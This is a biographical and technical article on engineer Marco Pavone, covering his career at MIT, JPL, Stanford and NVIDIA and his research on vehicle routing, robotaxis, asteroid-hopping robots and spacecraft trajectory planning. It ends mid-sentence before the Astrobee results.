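# Marco Pavone: career and research on self-driving cars and space robots

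## Education, posts and awards

Marco Pavone is an Italian engineer who works on autonomous cars, spacecraft and robots. As of November 2026, *Marco Pavone*, his author page at the chipmaker NVIDIA, lists him as vice president of autonomous systems and physical AI research. "Physical AI" means AI that senses and acts in the physical world. At Stanford University, he teaches aeronautics and astronautics and runs the Autonomous Systems Laboratory, which he founded. His research covers how to route vehicle fleets, robots for space, driving systems that learn from data, and ways to check that those systems are safe.

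An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without step-by-step human commands. A self-driving car does this by repeating four steps many times a second. It perceives, using camera images and other sensor readings to estimate where the road, the cars and the pedestrians are. It predicts where those road users will be over the next few seconds. It plans a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. Then it controls the steering, throttle and brakes to follow that path. An early mistake affects the later steps. If the car mistakes a cyclist for a signpost, it will predict that the cyclist stays still, and even a sound planner may then send the car into the cyclist's path. Proving the whole loop safe is hard, partly because nobody can list every situation a road will produce, and partly because a neural network trained on examples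 contains no written rule that an engineer could check. How it will behave in an out-of-distribution situation, one unlike its training data, is often unclear until the situation arises. Test driving provides only limited evidence of safety. If a car covers *n* miles without a fatal crash, this shows, at 95% confidence, only that its rate of fatal crashes is below about 3/*n* per mile. Demonstrating a rate under one per hundred million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, and strictly speaking a software update restarts the count.

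In an interview with the newspaper *la Repubblica*, summarized by AI4I, an Italian institute for industrial AI, Pavone said he wants robots to act safely even in "conditions different from those anticipated during the design phase."

### Catania and MIT

Pavone earned both of his Italian qualifications in Catania, Sicily. The title page of his doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Vehicle Routing for Robotic Networks* (2010), lists a Laurea (the Italian university degree) in computer engineering from the University of Catania, dated 2004, and a diploma from the Scuola Superiore di Catania, a selective honors school, dated 2005. Press accounts differ about his background. The news agency 9colonne introduced him in early 2026 as "originally from Turin," while AI4I's account of him begins in Sicily. 9colonne also says he studied in Catania, and his professional connection with Turin came much later.

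In an interview with *Corriere della Sera* that 9colonne reported, Pavone said that academic standards in Catania were high, including in exploration robotics, and that Mount Etna is a natural testing ground. He had recently returned to give a seminar, twenty years after graduating. But his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he added, "launched me into another world."

Pavone's doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics is dated June 2010. His thesis was about how to route several vehicles when requests for service keep arriving. His adviser was Emilio Frazzoli, then an associate professor in the department and now a professor in Zurich. Frazzoli "taught me what research really means," Pavone told the *Corriere*. The other members of the thesis committee were Jonathan How, another aerospace professor, and John Tsitsiklis, a professor of electrical engineering.

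In the acknowledgments of his thesis on vehicle routing, Pavone thanks Francesco Bullo, of the University of California at Santa Barbara, as an "unofficial" co-adviser who gave him a taste for mathematical rigor over long Skype calls about the finest details of their problems. Dimitri Bertsekas mentored him when he first taught. Among his collaborators, Stephen Smith contributed control theory, Alessandro Arsie mathematics and Jaime Ramirez spacecraft dynamics. Pavone went on to work on spacecraft after the thesis.

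### From JPL to a laboratory at Stanford

His first post was at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which builds and operates robotic space missions. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Marco Pavone*, a biography from his early years at Stanford, he was a research technologist in JPL's Robotics Section and worked on designing a mission to bring samples back from Mars.

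Pavone moved from JPL to Stanford sometime between mid-2010, when he finished at MIT, and the end of 2012. NASA named him as a Stanford researcher in a 2012 announcement carried by SpaceNews. According to 9colonne, he became a professor at 32. While an assistant professor, he was also a research affiliate of JPL.

At Stanford he set up the Autonomous Systems Laboratory. According to his IEEE Control Systems Society biography, the lab aims to develop methods for analyzing, designing and controlling autonomous systems, especially large robotic networks and aerospace vehicles. The group starts with theory, using tools from control, robotics, optimization and operations research (the mathematics of running complex operations well), then turns it into algorithms that are provably correct and fast enough for use in the field. Its early applications were robotic transport networks, sensor networks,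 spacecraft maneuvering close to other objects, and vehicles for extreme terrain on other planets.

Pavone's biography now lists self-driving cars first among his interests, ahead of aerospace vehicles and "future mobility systems." This order appears in AI4I's *Ensuring Physical AI safety in AI-enabled autonomous systems* (2025), for a seminar he gave in Turin on June 30, 2025. It could reflect the audience, since the talk was about cars, but Stanford and NVIDIA have used the same wording elsewhere, and it fits the direction of his jobs.

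The roster of the Stanford Autonomous Systems Laboratory lists thirteen doctoral students and three postdoctoral researchers, whose work covers a wide range of topics. Somrita Banerjee works on planning and control for space robots, and Rohan Sinha on trustworthy autonomy and out-of-distribution situations. Justin Luke studies how to connect fleets of electric self-driving taxis to the power grid. Devansh Jalota studies game theory and market design, which are relevant mainly to what happens when thousands of robots share a city. Luigi Di Lillo, of the reinsurance company Swiss Re, is an outside affiliate. Of the 34 visiting faculty, scholars and students listed, 16 came from ETH Zurich.

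The lab also records where thirty alumni went:

- Ten hold posts at universities, among them MIT, Princeton, Georgia Tech, the Technion and the National University of Singapore.
- Five went to Google or its AI laboratories.
- Four joined self-driving companies: two Zoox, one Waymo and one Nuro.
- Three are at JPL, and one is at the rocket company Blue Origin.
- Two are at NVIDIA Research, and a third, Karen Leung, passed through it on the way to the University of Washington.
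- The remaining five went to Lyft, OpenAI, the Toyota Research Institute, the robotics company Dexterity and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

Parts of this list are out of date. The lab still lists three people at Google Brain, which Google merged into Google DeepMind in 2023. But the list is useful as a record of first or second jobs. Former members work at both JPL and NVIDIA, the two outside organizations where Pavone has held a post.

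Pavone directs or co-directs the Center for Automotive Research at Stanford (Stanford's descriptions vary). AI4I's 2025 biography says he also leads the Stanford Center for Aerospace Autonomy Research. He holds courtesy appointments in electrical engineering and computer science, which formally link him to those departments but are not additional jobs. His courses include a two-part introduction to robot autonomy and a class on optimal and learning-based control.

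### NVIDIA, and his rank at Stanford

Pavone was working at NVIDIA by November 2024, when *Marco Pavone*, his profile on the academic conference site Researchr, listed him as a "Distinguished Research Scientist" leading autonomous vehicle research there. The year he joined is uncertain. The dates for his later titles show when each was in use, not when he received it. In April 2025 NVIDIA called him director of autonomous vehicle research and noted that he was on partial leave from Stanford. He was senior director by that June, when he gave the Turin seminar with Riccardo Mariani, an NVIDIA vice president for safety. By November 2026 he was a vice president, and his field had widened from autonomous vehicles to autonomous systems and physical AI in general.

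The titles above are all research titles, but people outside NVIDIA sometimes overstate Pavone's job there. 9colonne wrote that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, had entrusted him with developing self-driving cars, though the same article later calls him head of research for Alpamayo, the set of driving models and tools that NVIDIA announced in January 2026. Pavone named Alpamayo after a mountain in the Andes.

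Sources differ on his rank at Stanford. In November 2026 NVIDIA described him as "a Professor of Aeronautics and Astronautics," which, taken strictly, means a full professor, the rank above associate professor. Pavone's own Stanford page, *Marco Pavone*, gave his rank as "Associate Professor" in July 2026, as did Stanford University's biography, also titled *Marco Pavone*, in August. At least part of that biography was well over a year out of date, since it gave his NVIDIA title as Distinguished Research Scientist.

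Stanford's published lists of promotions are stronger evidence. Stanford University's *Faculty Milestone Celebration* (2026) lists 202 faculty members who gained tenure or a full professorship between fall 2022 and winter 2026, including Sigrid Elschot and Grace Gao from Pavone's department, but not Pavone. He is also absent from the promotions in Stanford University's *Report of the president* (2026), which the president approved after reviews in January, February and March 2026 and which include that of his colleague Kentaro Hara.

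So Pavone was almost certainly an associate professor into the spring of 2026, and probably into the summer. These documents would all fit a promotion in the second half of the year, but they would also fit NVIDIA using "professor" loosely, as people often do for any professorial rank. "Associate professor" is the safer description until Stanford announces a change.

Pavone is president of the scientific committee of AI4I, an institute in Turin. According to the institute, he helps build its international scientific standing and link research with industry. AI4I connects his role with a program it runs with the Fondazione Compagnia di San Paolo to attract leading scientists to Italy. He has also spoken at "Officine d'Intelligenza," the institute's national forum on AI and industry.

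### Awards

US government agencies gave Pavone most of his prizes when he was a young researcher, and several included research money. The judges chose him for what they expected him to do next, so the prizes are good evidence of how reviewers rated his promise in the 2010s but weaker evidence of how the work turned out.

Pavone's first awards came from NASA. In 2011 it made him a fellow of NIAC, its program for unusual, early-stage space concepts. In 2012 it selected him and his Stanford colleague Debbie Senesky for Early Career Faculty awards, part of a grants program to speed up the development of space technology.

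The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, gave Pavone a CAREER award, its grant for faculty near the start of their careers. Pramod Khargonekar, then NSF's head of engineering, told the recipients in *NSF Engineering CAREER Class of 2015* (2015) that the award signaled a belief in their "great potential," and urged them to be ambitious over the next five years. Stanford Engineering's *Five faculty members receive NSF early career development awards* reported that Pavone's grant was for models and control methods to coordinate fleets of self-driving vehicles. The exact year is uncertain, but the grant very likely came before January 2017, because the early IEEE biography includes it and leaves out the presidential award of that month, which hardly anyone would omit.

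The same reasoning helps date his Young Investigator award from the Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's research funder. The award is missing from the IEEE biography but appears in a later one that Georgia Tech used for a seminar. The Office of Naval Research's *From Robotics to Lasers* (2017) reports that the Navy chose 33 people, all within five years of starting a tenure-track post, from over 360 applicants in that year's round. A typical grant was $510,000 over three years. If the same five-year limit applied to Pavone, who was at Stanford by 2012, he must have won his award by about 2017.

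Pavone's best-known award is the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), which President Clinton created in 1996. The White House's *President Obama Honors Federally-Funded Early-Career Scientists* (January 9, 2017) describes it as the government's highest honor for scientists and engineers at the start of their independent careers. Federal agencies nominate candidates for innovative research and service to the community. Pavone was one of 102 recipients and one of five nominated by NASA, three of whom worked at the agency's own centers. Because NASA nominated him, the award was presumably for his space research rather than his work on self-driving taxis.

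In 2019, the Robotics Science and Systems Foundation, which runs one of the main research conferences in robotics, gave its Early-Career Spotlight to Pavone and to Angela Schoellig of the University of Toronto. The foundation intends the award for early-career researchers with "outstanding accomplishments and exceptional potential". Sertac Karaman, whom Pavone had thanked in his thesis for "countless discussions on every possible topic", won it in 2017.

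His smaller honors include a Hellman Faculty Scholar award and a place on an American Society for Engineering Education list of twenty highly promising investigators under 40. Stanford University also mentions best-paper "nominations or awards" at seven conferences, without saying how many he won. The Stanford AI Lab's *Congratulations to Marco Pavone* confirms one win, the best paper award at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference, for work on AI safety in autonomous systems.

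## Routing fleets of vehicles and self-driving taxis

Dynamic vehicle routing means planning routes for several vehicles while new service requests keep arriving at random times and places. Pavone's thesis opens with the example of a team of drones in a region full of sensors. When a sensor raises an alarm, a drone has to fly there and take a closer look. Fixed routes don't work because nobody knows where or when the next alarm will come. The drones need a policy, or rule, for changing their routes as requests come in. A good policy keeps the average wait short and stops the backlog from growing without limit.

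### Why re-planning can fail

Pavone gives an example in which the obvious policy, recomputing the best routes at every new request, never serves anyone. A vehicle moves at speed 1 along a road of length 1, and requests appear only at the two ends, 0 and 1. The vehicle starts at 0 and sets off toward a request at 1. Just before it reaches the midpoint, a request appears at 0. The vehicle is still slightly closer to 0, so turning back gives the smaller total wait. Just before it gets back to the point 1/3, another request appears at 1, where two are now waiting. At exactly 1/3, the two choices would tie: going to 0 first means waits of 1/3, 4/3 and 4/3, going to 1 first means waits of 2/3, 2/3 and 5/3, and both add up to 3. Because the vehicle has not quite reached 1/3, going to 1 first is better, and it turns again. If requests keep coming at the wrong moments, the vehicle shuttles forever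 between the midpoint and turning points that creep toward it (1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on), even though every decision is the best one for the requests waiting at the time.

The example's timing is contrived, since requests have to arrive faster and faster. But the example shows that solving each momentary problem perfectly does not guarantee good results in the long run. *Dynamic Vehicle Routing for Robotic Systems* (Bullo, Frazzoli and colleagues, 2011), a survey that Pavone co-wrote, still uses re-planning in most of its policies and treats how often to re-plan as part of the problem. It also warns against serving requests in order of arrival, because vehicles then waste time crossing the area, and above a certain arrival rate the backlog grows without bound.

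Pavone's alternative, which he calls algorithmic queueing theory, models the fleet and its requests as a queue. He then proves a limit on performance that no algorithm can beat, and designs an algorithm that reaches this limit or comes within a constant factor of it. Engineers can use the limit to judge how much a policy could be improved. For example, if a policy's average wait is at most twice the limit, no other policy can cut that wait by more than half. The approach relies on a simplified model, in which requests are independent of each other and arrive at a steady average rate.

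Dimitris Bertsimas and Garrett van Ryzin had used queueing methods on the simplest version of the problem. Pavone extended their approach to handle requests with deadlines, requests with different priorities, and requests for transporting passengers or goods.

### The load factor and the limit on waiting

In the basic model, *m* vehicles travel at constant speed *v*. Requests arrive at an average rate of λ, and each needs on-site service lasting *s* on average. The load factor, ρ = λ*s*/*m*, is the share of the fleet's time taken up by on-site service. It must stay below 1, because the vehicles also need time to travel.

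As ρ approaches 1, the average time *T* from a request's arrival to the end of its service obeys this bound, which Pavone takes from Bertsimas and Van Ryzin:

*T* ≥ (β²/2) × λ × [∫ √*f*(*x*) d*x*]² / [*m*² *v*² (1 − ρ)²]

- β is a constant, about 0.712, from the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of points. For many random points, the shortest tour has a length of about β times the square root of (number of points × area).
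- *f*(*x*) is the density of requests at location *x*, and the integral runs over the whole service area. If requests are equally likely everywhere, the squared bracket is simply the area, *A*. This is the worst case, because clustered requests need less driving.

The bound applies to policies that give every neighborhood the same average wait. A policy that favors busy neighborhoods can shorten the average wait somewhat when requests cluster, but as ρ nears 1, its wait grows in the same way.

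The formula can be derived from a policy that attains the bound. The policy divides the area into many thin wedges, each of which collects a list of requests. When a list is full, the next free vehicle takes the shortest tour through it. If the full lists hold *n* requests in total, and requests are spread evenly, a vehicle drives about β√(*A*/*n*) per request. Its time per request is then *s* + β√(*A*/*n*)/*v*. The fleet can keep up only if this is less than *m*/λ, so *n* must exceed β²λ²*A*/[*m*²*v*²(1 − ρ)²]. A list takes *n*/λ to fill, so the average request waits *n*/(2λ), and the tour adds little. Substituting the smallest workable *n* gives the bound.

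A busy fleet has to let requests pile up, because its driving is efficient only when the list of waiting requests is long. The wait grows roughly as 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the fleet's load, compared with 1/(1 − ρ) in a textbook queue at a single counter. If more requests arrive and raise the same fleet's load from 0.90 to 0.95, the wait becomes about 4.2 times as long, although the fleet is handling less than 6% more work. Halving (1 − ρ) multiplies the wait by four, and the higher arrival rate multiplies it by a further 0.95/0.90.

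The formula also shows how much a few extra vehicles help. The term *m*(1 − ρ) equals *m* − λ*s*, the average number of vehicles not busy with on-site service. With 100 vehicles at a load of 0.95, that number is five. Adding five vehicles doubles it to ten and cuts the bound to a quarter. The formula describes a limit near full load, so these figures are only approximate at the new load of about 0.90.

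When requests are rare, the best policy is for each vehicle to park at a spot chosen to minimize the average distance to the next request, serve the requests nearest to it, and return. This policy fails as requests become more frequent, which is a problem for a fleet whose load changes through the day.

### Dividing the area among the vehicles

The wedge policy needs a central dispatcher who holds all the lists. To avoid this, Pavone gives each vehicle its own region. Each vehicle has a reference point *g* and an adjustable weight *w*, and each location *x* belongs to the vehicle with the smallest value of (distance from *x* to *g*)² − *w*. The vehicles adjust their weights, which moves the borders between neighboring regions, until every region has an equal share of the expected work. Each vehicle then plans tours only within its own region.

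Near full load, this division does not lengthen waits if requests are spread evenly. Each of the *m* vehicles then has 1/*m* of the area and 1/*m* of the requests, and putting *A*/*m* and λ/*m* into the single-vehicle formula gives the same bound as for the whole fleet. Pavone's distributed policy is optimal in this case, and also when on-site service takes negligible time. In other cases near full load, its average wait is within a constant factor of the best possible. If vehicles join or leave, or requests become more frequent, the fleet can adapt without a new central plan.

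### From drones to taxis

The thesis also has a chapter on transport, in which each request has a pick-up point and a destination. Passengers' trips move the vehicles around, so in the morning cars pile up in business districts while people in residential areas wait. Rebalancing means driving the empty vehicles back to where passengers are waiting. Car-sharing companies can pay people to do this, but then the drivers pile up in the wrong places too. The attraction of autonomous mobility-on-demand, in which passengers call rides from a shared fleet of self-driving cars, is that the cars can rebalance themselves.

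The 2014 paper *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Design and Evaluation of Automated Mobility-on-Demand* estimated how many shared cars could replace all personal transport in Singapore. Spieser, Treleaven and colleagues, including Pavone and his former adviser Frazzoli, scaled up 56,673 trips from a 2008 survey of 10,840 households to represent the whole population. They used a week of location data from more than 10,000 taxis for traffic speeds.

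The first calculation was of the smallest fleet that could keep up with demand at all, which came to 92,693 cars, or about one for every 12 households. It compared the distance the cars must drive in a day with the distance one car can cover. The required distance includes the passengers' trips and the empty driving from one passenger's destination to the next one's starting point. The minimum for the empty driving is known as the earth mover's distance. If the drop-off points are a heap of earth and the pick-up points are the shape it should take, this is the least average distance the earth has to move.

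Waits with so few cars would be unacceptable. In simulations, waits peaked at around 30 minutes with 250,000 cars and at just under 15 minutes with 300,000. The larger fleet would be 38% the size of Singapore's 2011 total of 779,890 passenger vehicles, even though it would also carry people who now take the bus or train. However, car owners might not accept a rush-hour wait of nearly 15 minutes.

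Spieser and colleagues also estimated that a shared car would cost its user $17,522 a year, against $32,622 for a private car. Only $5,599 of the difference is money. The rest is the value of time saved, which depends heavily on their assumption that an hour in a self-driving car is much less burdensome than an hour at the wheel.

Zhang and Pavone (2014), in *Control of Robotic Mobility-On-Demand Systems*, studied Manhattan using 439,950 taxi trips from March 1, 2012. They grouped the trips around 100 stations and modeled the cars as a queue at each one. In the model, passengers arrive at random and give up if no car is available. Without rebalancing, the system always loses some passengers, no matter how many cars it has, because cars gather at some stations and leave others short.

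Zhang and Pavone represented rebalancing as "virtual passengers" who call empty cars from one station to another. They proved that the best rates for these calls can be found by solving a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The program minimizes the number of empty cars on the road while keeping the number of cars leaving each station equal to the number arriving. If ten more passengers an hour arrive at a station than leave it, ten more empty cars an hour must leave than arrive.

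At the evening peak of 29,485 requests an hour, about 8,000 cars would give a passenger a 95% chance of finding one immediately. In a more realistic simulation, where passengers wait in line, the average wait was 2.5 minutes with 8,000 cars and peaked below 5 minutes with 7,000. The paper puts 8,000 cars at about 60% of New York's taxi fleet, but the city's 13,300 taxis also served other boroughs, and only about 85% of their trips were within Manhattan. Scaling the taxi fleet down to match gives a figure nearer 70%.

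Both studies estimated travel times from existing traffic, and their main calculations left out any slowdown that the fleet itself would cause.

### Do empty cars add to congestion?

A shared fleet needs fewer cars, but each one drives much more, some of the time without passengers. Spieser and colleagues conceded that the total distance driven in Singapore would rise, and that cheap, convenient rides might also lead people to travel more. Critics concluded that robotaxis would make traffic jams worse.

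Zhang, Rossi and Pavone (2016), in *Routing Autonomous Vehicles in Congested Transportation Networks*, argued that an operator controls the routes of its empty cars and can keep them off full roads. Their main theorem is that if the cars carrying passengers fit on the roads without congestion, the empty cars can always be routed so that they fit too. Pavone's NSF CAREER award partly funded the work, and a journal version followed in 2018 with Hindy as a fourth author.

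The argument rests on the fact that, over time, as many cars must leave any district as enter it. If more passengers ride in than out during the morning, empty cars have to drive out against the main flow. They will fit if the roads out of the district can carry as much traffic as the roads in.

The theorem therefore depends on several conditions:

- The road network must be symmetric: for any district, the total capacity of the roads in must equal that of the roads out. Individual streets can still be one-way. The authors checked map data for New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and other US cities and found them very close to symmetric.
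- Demand must be known and steady, or at least change slowly compared with the length of a trip.
- The passenger trips alone must not already overload the roads.
- The operator must coordinate the routes of the whole fleet.

The theorem also uses a generous definition of congestion, in which cars travel at full speed until a road reaches its capacity. On real roads they slow down earlier. A standard formula, used in the paper's simulations, multiplies full-speed travel time by 1 + 0.15 × (flow/capacity)⁴. If empty cars take a road from half full to full, the delay rises from about 1% to 15%, but the road is still uncongested by the theorem's definition.

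In tests on a map of Manhattan with roads close to their limit, rebalancing lengthened travel times by only 2.12%. When the researchers made the road network asymmetric by halving the capacity of all northbound avenues, the increase was still only 4.12%. They then simulated 7,000 cars over two hours, with demand from real taxi trips. A method that ignored traffic had an average of 1,489 empty cars rebalancing at any time, and passengers waited 406 seconds on average. The researchers' traffic-aware method needed only 204 and cut the average wait to 164 seconds. A badly coordinated fleet could therefore do what critics feared.

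Finding the best plan for each car is much harder than finding average flows. In *Congestion-Aware Randomized Routing in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2016), Rossi, Zhang and Pavone proved that planning for each car is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They presented a randomized algorithm that quickly finds a plan that causes little congestion and uses close to the fewest cars possible.

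If the cars are electric, the operator also has to decide where and when to charge them. A car cannot carry passengers while it charges, and thousands of cars charging at once can strain the local grid. But a coordinated fleet can shift its charging to places and times with spare power. Pavone and his colleagues modeled how the fleet and the power grid affect each other and developed algorithms to coordinate them. *Scalable and Congestion-aware Routing for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand via Frank-Wolfe Optimization* (2019) cites this work and a similar study of public transport.

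### Robotaxis in service

Robotaxi companies now run fleets large enough for a rough comparison with these models. In *Why, Robot*, Smith (2026) describes Awad Abdelhalim's study of the first thousand days of commercial service in California. Robotaxis drove about 45% of their miles without a passenger, much like ordinary taxis. The average empty time between rides had fallen from 28 minutes in 2023 to 18.

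More recent figures are worse. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the state regulator's data on Waymo, the leading US operator. From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, 47.9% of them with no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50%, while rides fell by 3%. The data can't show why, but Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for service in new areas, or that a pause in freeway driving may have left them badly distributed.

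The 2016 simulation had much less empty driving. Its completed rides imply that about 1,800 cars were carrying passengers at any moment and 204 were rebalancing, so only about one moving car in ten was empty. Part of the gap comes from the setting, two busy hours in one of the densest parts of the United States. The simulation also grouped requests at 88 points and so largely left out the drive to each passenger's door. Parking may explain another part, because Zhang and Pavone assumed that an idle car can always park at once, whereas press reports from several cities describe empty robotaxis driving around between rides. Abdelhalim also points to the miles that cars drive from their depots to spread out across the service area.

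The mileage totals show that central control of a fleet does not guarantee low empty mileage. They do not refute the congestion theorem, because they do not show which roads the empty cars used or how full those roads were.

Fleet use is harder to judge because Waymo does not publish detailed fleet sizes. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. With about 51,000 rides a day in California in September, each car averaged at most 24 rides a day. Each of the 8,000 cars in the Manhattan study would have made about 55 a day. But Waymo's rides averaged 4.25 miles, while those in the 2016 Manhattan simulation averaged less than two miles, so the gap in passenger miles per car is much smaller.

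## Robots for asteroids and spacecraft

Pavone's space research began with the problem of moving around on an asteroid, where a vehicle can't simply drive to its destination, and later turned to spacecraft that plan their own movements. Two of the technologies described here have worked aboard the International Space Station: a planner for a small flying robot, and an adhesive modeled on gecko feet, which was mostly other people's work. The hopping robot has been tested in weightlessness only on aircraft, and its proposed mission to a Martian moon was studied only on paper. The newest planners have run only in simulation and on laboratory hardware.

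### Hopping instead of driving

The less a rover weighs, the less its wheels can push against the ground before they slip. According to JPL's project page, *Hedgehog*, gravity on small bodies is 1,000 to 100,000 times weaker than the gravity rovers normally operate in. On Mars's moon Phobos, a 15-kilogram rover would weigh about as much as a 9-gram object does on Earth. *Spacecraft/Rover Hybrids for the Exploration of Small Solar System Bodies* (Pavone, Castillo-Rogez and colleagues, 2017) cites JPL studies that limit wheeled vehicles there to about 1.5 millimeters a second, at which 100 meters takes more than 18 hours. Legged robots would have to anchor themselves in soil of unknown strength, and thrusters could contaminate the surface the mission is meant to study.

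Pavone and his JPL colleagues designed a hopping robot, a "spacecraft/rover hybrid" later called Hedgehog. It is a cube with a spike on each corner and three flywheels inside, at right angles to each other. It has no external wheels, legs or thrusters, so everything fits in one sealed box.

To hop, the robot first spins up a flywheel slowly. This pushes the body the other way, but too weakly to tip it over. Then a belt tightens around the flywheel's rim and stops it almost at once. The flywheel's angular momentum passes to the body, which starts to turn. Because its lower spikes are planted on the ground, the body pivots over them, and if it turns fast enough it takes off. The launch speed is

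*v* = η *l* ω, with η = *I*f / (*I*p + *m* *l*²)

Here ω is the flywheel's speed before braking, *l* the distance from the robot's center to a spike tip, *m* the robot's mass, and *I*f and *I*p the rotational inertias of the flywheel and the robot. On level ground, a cube takes off at 45 degrees and travels *v*²/*g* before it first lands, where *g* is the local gravity.

The factor η is also the share of the flywheel's energy that goes into the hop. It is only about 1% for the prototype, which carries dead weight in place of instruments. Longer spikes would let the robot clear bigger rocks but would lower η further. Gravity on Phobos is so weak that a launch at 0.76 meters per second, slower than a walk, still carries the robot 100 meters in about three minutes. The same launch on Earth would carry it 6 centimeters. Allowing for spin-up and bouncing, Pavone and colleagues estimated that the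 robot would average 7 centimeters per second on Phobos with 10-meter hops and over 20 centimeters per second with 100-meter hops.

When the flywheel spins more slowly, the robot tumbles onto its next face without leaving the ground. Tumbling is more precise, but it doesn't work on uphill slopes steeper than about 30 degrees. The robot can also twist in place to point a camera.

Landing is the hard part, because the robot can't steer in flight and may bounce unpredictably, as the Philae lander did on a comet. The solution is to correct its position with further hops and tumbles, which JPL compares to golf, where each stroke should bring the ball closer to the hole. In the team's simulations, this brought the robot to within about 20 centimeters of its target, roughly the robot's own width, even over rough terrain.

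To test the launches, the team built a motorized crane at Stanford that holds up nearly all of the robot's weight and follows it as it moves. With the crane simulating a thousandth of Earth's gravity, the robot made 30 hops aimed at 1 meter. They averaged 0.94 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.07 meters. The robot's final resting place varied much more, because small differences in spin at landing changed the bounces. The crane's frame also disturbed the robot's rotation, so the bounces were not quite realistic.

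The team then tested the robot on four flights of a NASA aircraft that flies parabolas to produce brief near-weightlessness. Only 74 of 190 parabolas gave a usable experiment. The others failed because of unsuitable gravity, badly timed releases, software bugs, operator error or wireless interference. In the hops that worked, the team's models predicted launch speed to within about 10% and direction to within about 5 degrees on average. But gravity on the aircraft varied by 0.02 g, more than thirty times the gravity on Phobos, so the flights could test how the robot pushes off but not a long hop or a landing. The models also fitted loose sand poorly, because the robot's spikes sink into it.

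NASA funded this work through its NIAC program. The goal of the second phase, which ended in December 2017, was to raise the robot's mobility and navigation systems from level 2 to level 3.5 on NASA's readiness scale, where level 9 means proven in flight. The Phobos mission, which would use a 25-kilogram version of the robot, was intended only as a concept. Pavone and colleagues suggested that a larger mission could carry several of the robots as extra payload, and left the deployment and landing for future work. JPL's project page doesn't mention any mission that would carry one.

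### A gripper modeled on gecko feet

Catching a dead satellite poses a similar problem, because a clumsy push sends it drifting away. According to Stanford University's *Stanford engineers design a robotic gripper for cleaning up space debris*, suction cups don't work in a vacuum, tape can't withstand the temperature swings, and magnets hold only magnetic objects. In June 2017, researchers from Stanford and JPL described an alternative gripper in *Science Robotics*. Its patches of dry adhesive stick when pulled sideways and let go when the pull stops, so it doesn't need to squeeze the object. A mechanism spreads the load across the patches, and the wrist gives way if the force gets too high.

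Science News' *Gecko-inspired robot grippers could grab hold of space junk* reports that the team tried the gripper on a NASA microgravity aircraft. The gripper grabbed and released a cube that stood in for satellites, a cylinder for spent rockets or fuel tanks, and a beach ball for pressure vessels. The prototype was made of plywood and rubber bands and would not have survived outside the station, according to Tech Briefs' *robotic gripper cleans up space debris* (2017).

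Pavone is not among the 2017 paper's eleven authors, but the publication list of Stanford's Biomimetics and Dextrous Manipulation Lab includes him as an author of a related paper on the forces and twisting that a gripper for curved surfaces can take. His group also worked with Mark Cutkosky, a senior author of the 2017 paper, on a version of the gripper for Astrobee, NASA's free-flying robot on the space station. *Design and Development of a Gecko-Adhesive Gripper for the Astrobee Free-Flying Robot* (Cauligi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this version. The lab reports that researchers have since tested gecko-inspired adhesives with Astrobee aboard the station.

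### Finding a path among obstacles

Pavone's group has done more work on planning how a robot or spacecraft should move. The planner for a craft that can move in three directions and turn about three axes must search a six-dimensional space. A grid with 100 steps along each dimension would have a trillion points, so planners usually try random points instead.

The fast marching tree algorithm, which Janson, Schmerling and colleagues (2013), in *Fast Marching Tree*, developed with Pavone, works like this:

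1. Scatter a fixed number of random points through the obstacle-free part of the space, and start a tree of paths at the robot's position.
2. From the tree's active points, which at first means only the start, pick the one that is cheapest to reach.
3. For each nearby point not yet in the tree, find the cheapest link from any active point close to it, ignoring obstacles.
4. Check only that link for collisions. If it is clear, add the new point to the tree and make it active. If it is blocked, leave the point for later.
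5. Retire the point picked in step 2 and repeat. Stop when the cheapest active point lies in the goal area, or report failure if no active points remain.

Step 4 saves time because collision checks are often the slowest part of planning, and the algorithm makes one where a more careful method might make many. It occasionally misses a better link as a result, but Janson and colleagues proved that such misses become vanishingly rare as the number of points grows, and that the chance of the path being more than, say, 1% worse than the optimum shrinks toward zero.

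They also gave the first bound on how fast planners of this kind approach the optimum. Under certain conditions, the error shrinks roughly as *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of points and *d* the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes about 4 times as many points in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six. In experiments with two to seven dimensions, the algorithm found better paths than two leading planners, PRM* and RRT*, in the same amount of time. Sertac Karaman and Pavone's former adviser, Emilio Frazzoli, had proved in 2011 that those two planners also approach the optimum as the number of points grows.

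The basic version connects points with straight lines, which a spacecraft often can't follow because of its momentum and, in orbit, the planet's gravity. In 2014, Schmerling and others extended the algorithm to vehicles with such constraints.

### A learned first guess

Another approach starts with a rough trajectory and improves it. Rotation and obstacles make the problem non-convex, so there can be many solutions that no small change improves, some much worse than others. Sequential convex programming replaces the problem with an easier approximation that holds near the current trajectory, solves that, and repeats from the new trajectory until the result stops changing significantly. A good first guess can save many rounds, which matters because spacecraft computers are slow.

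Pavone's group trained a neural network to supply that guess. For *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025) solved about 13,000 random planning problems on the ground with their own optimizer, GuSTO. The network learned from these examples to turn a start, a goal and an obstacle's shape into an approximate trajectory. On the robot, GuSTO starts from this trajectory and still applies the limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. A bad guess can waste time or lead to a worse path, but it doesn't relax the safety limits.

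The team tested the method on Astrobee, a 30-centimeter cube that moves by blowing out cabin air, on February 13, 2025. The session took four hours, plus 35 minutes of astronauts' time for setup and cleanup. Astrobee flew 18 trajectories, some of them around obstacles that existed only in software, so it couldn't hit them. It flew each trajectory twice, once with GuSTO starting from a straight line and once from the network's guess. The average planning times were:

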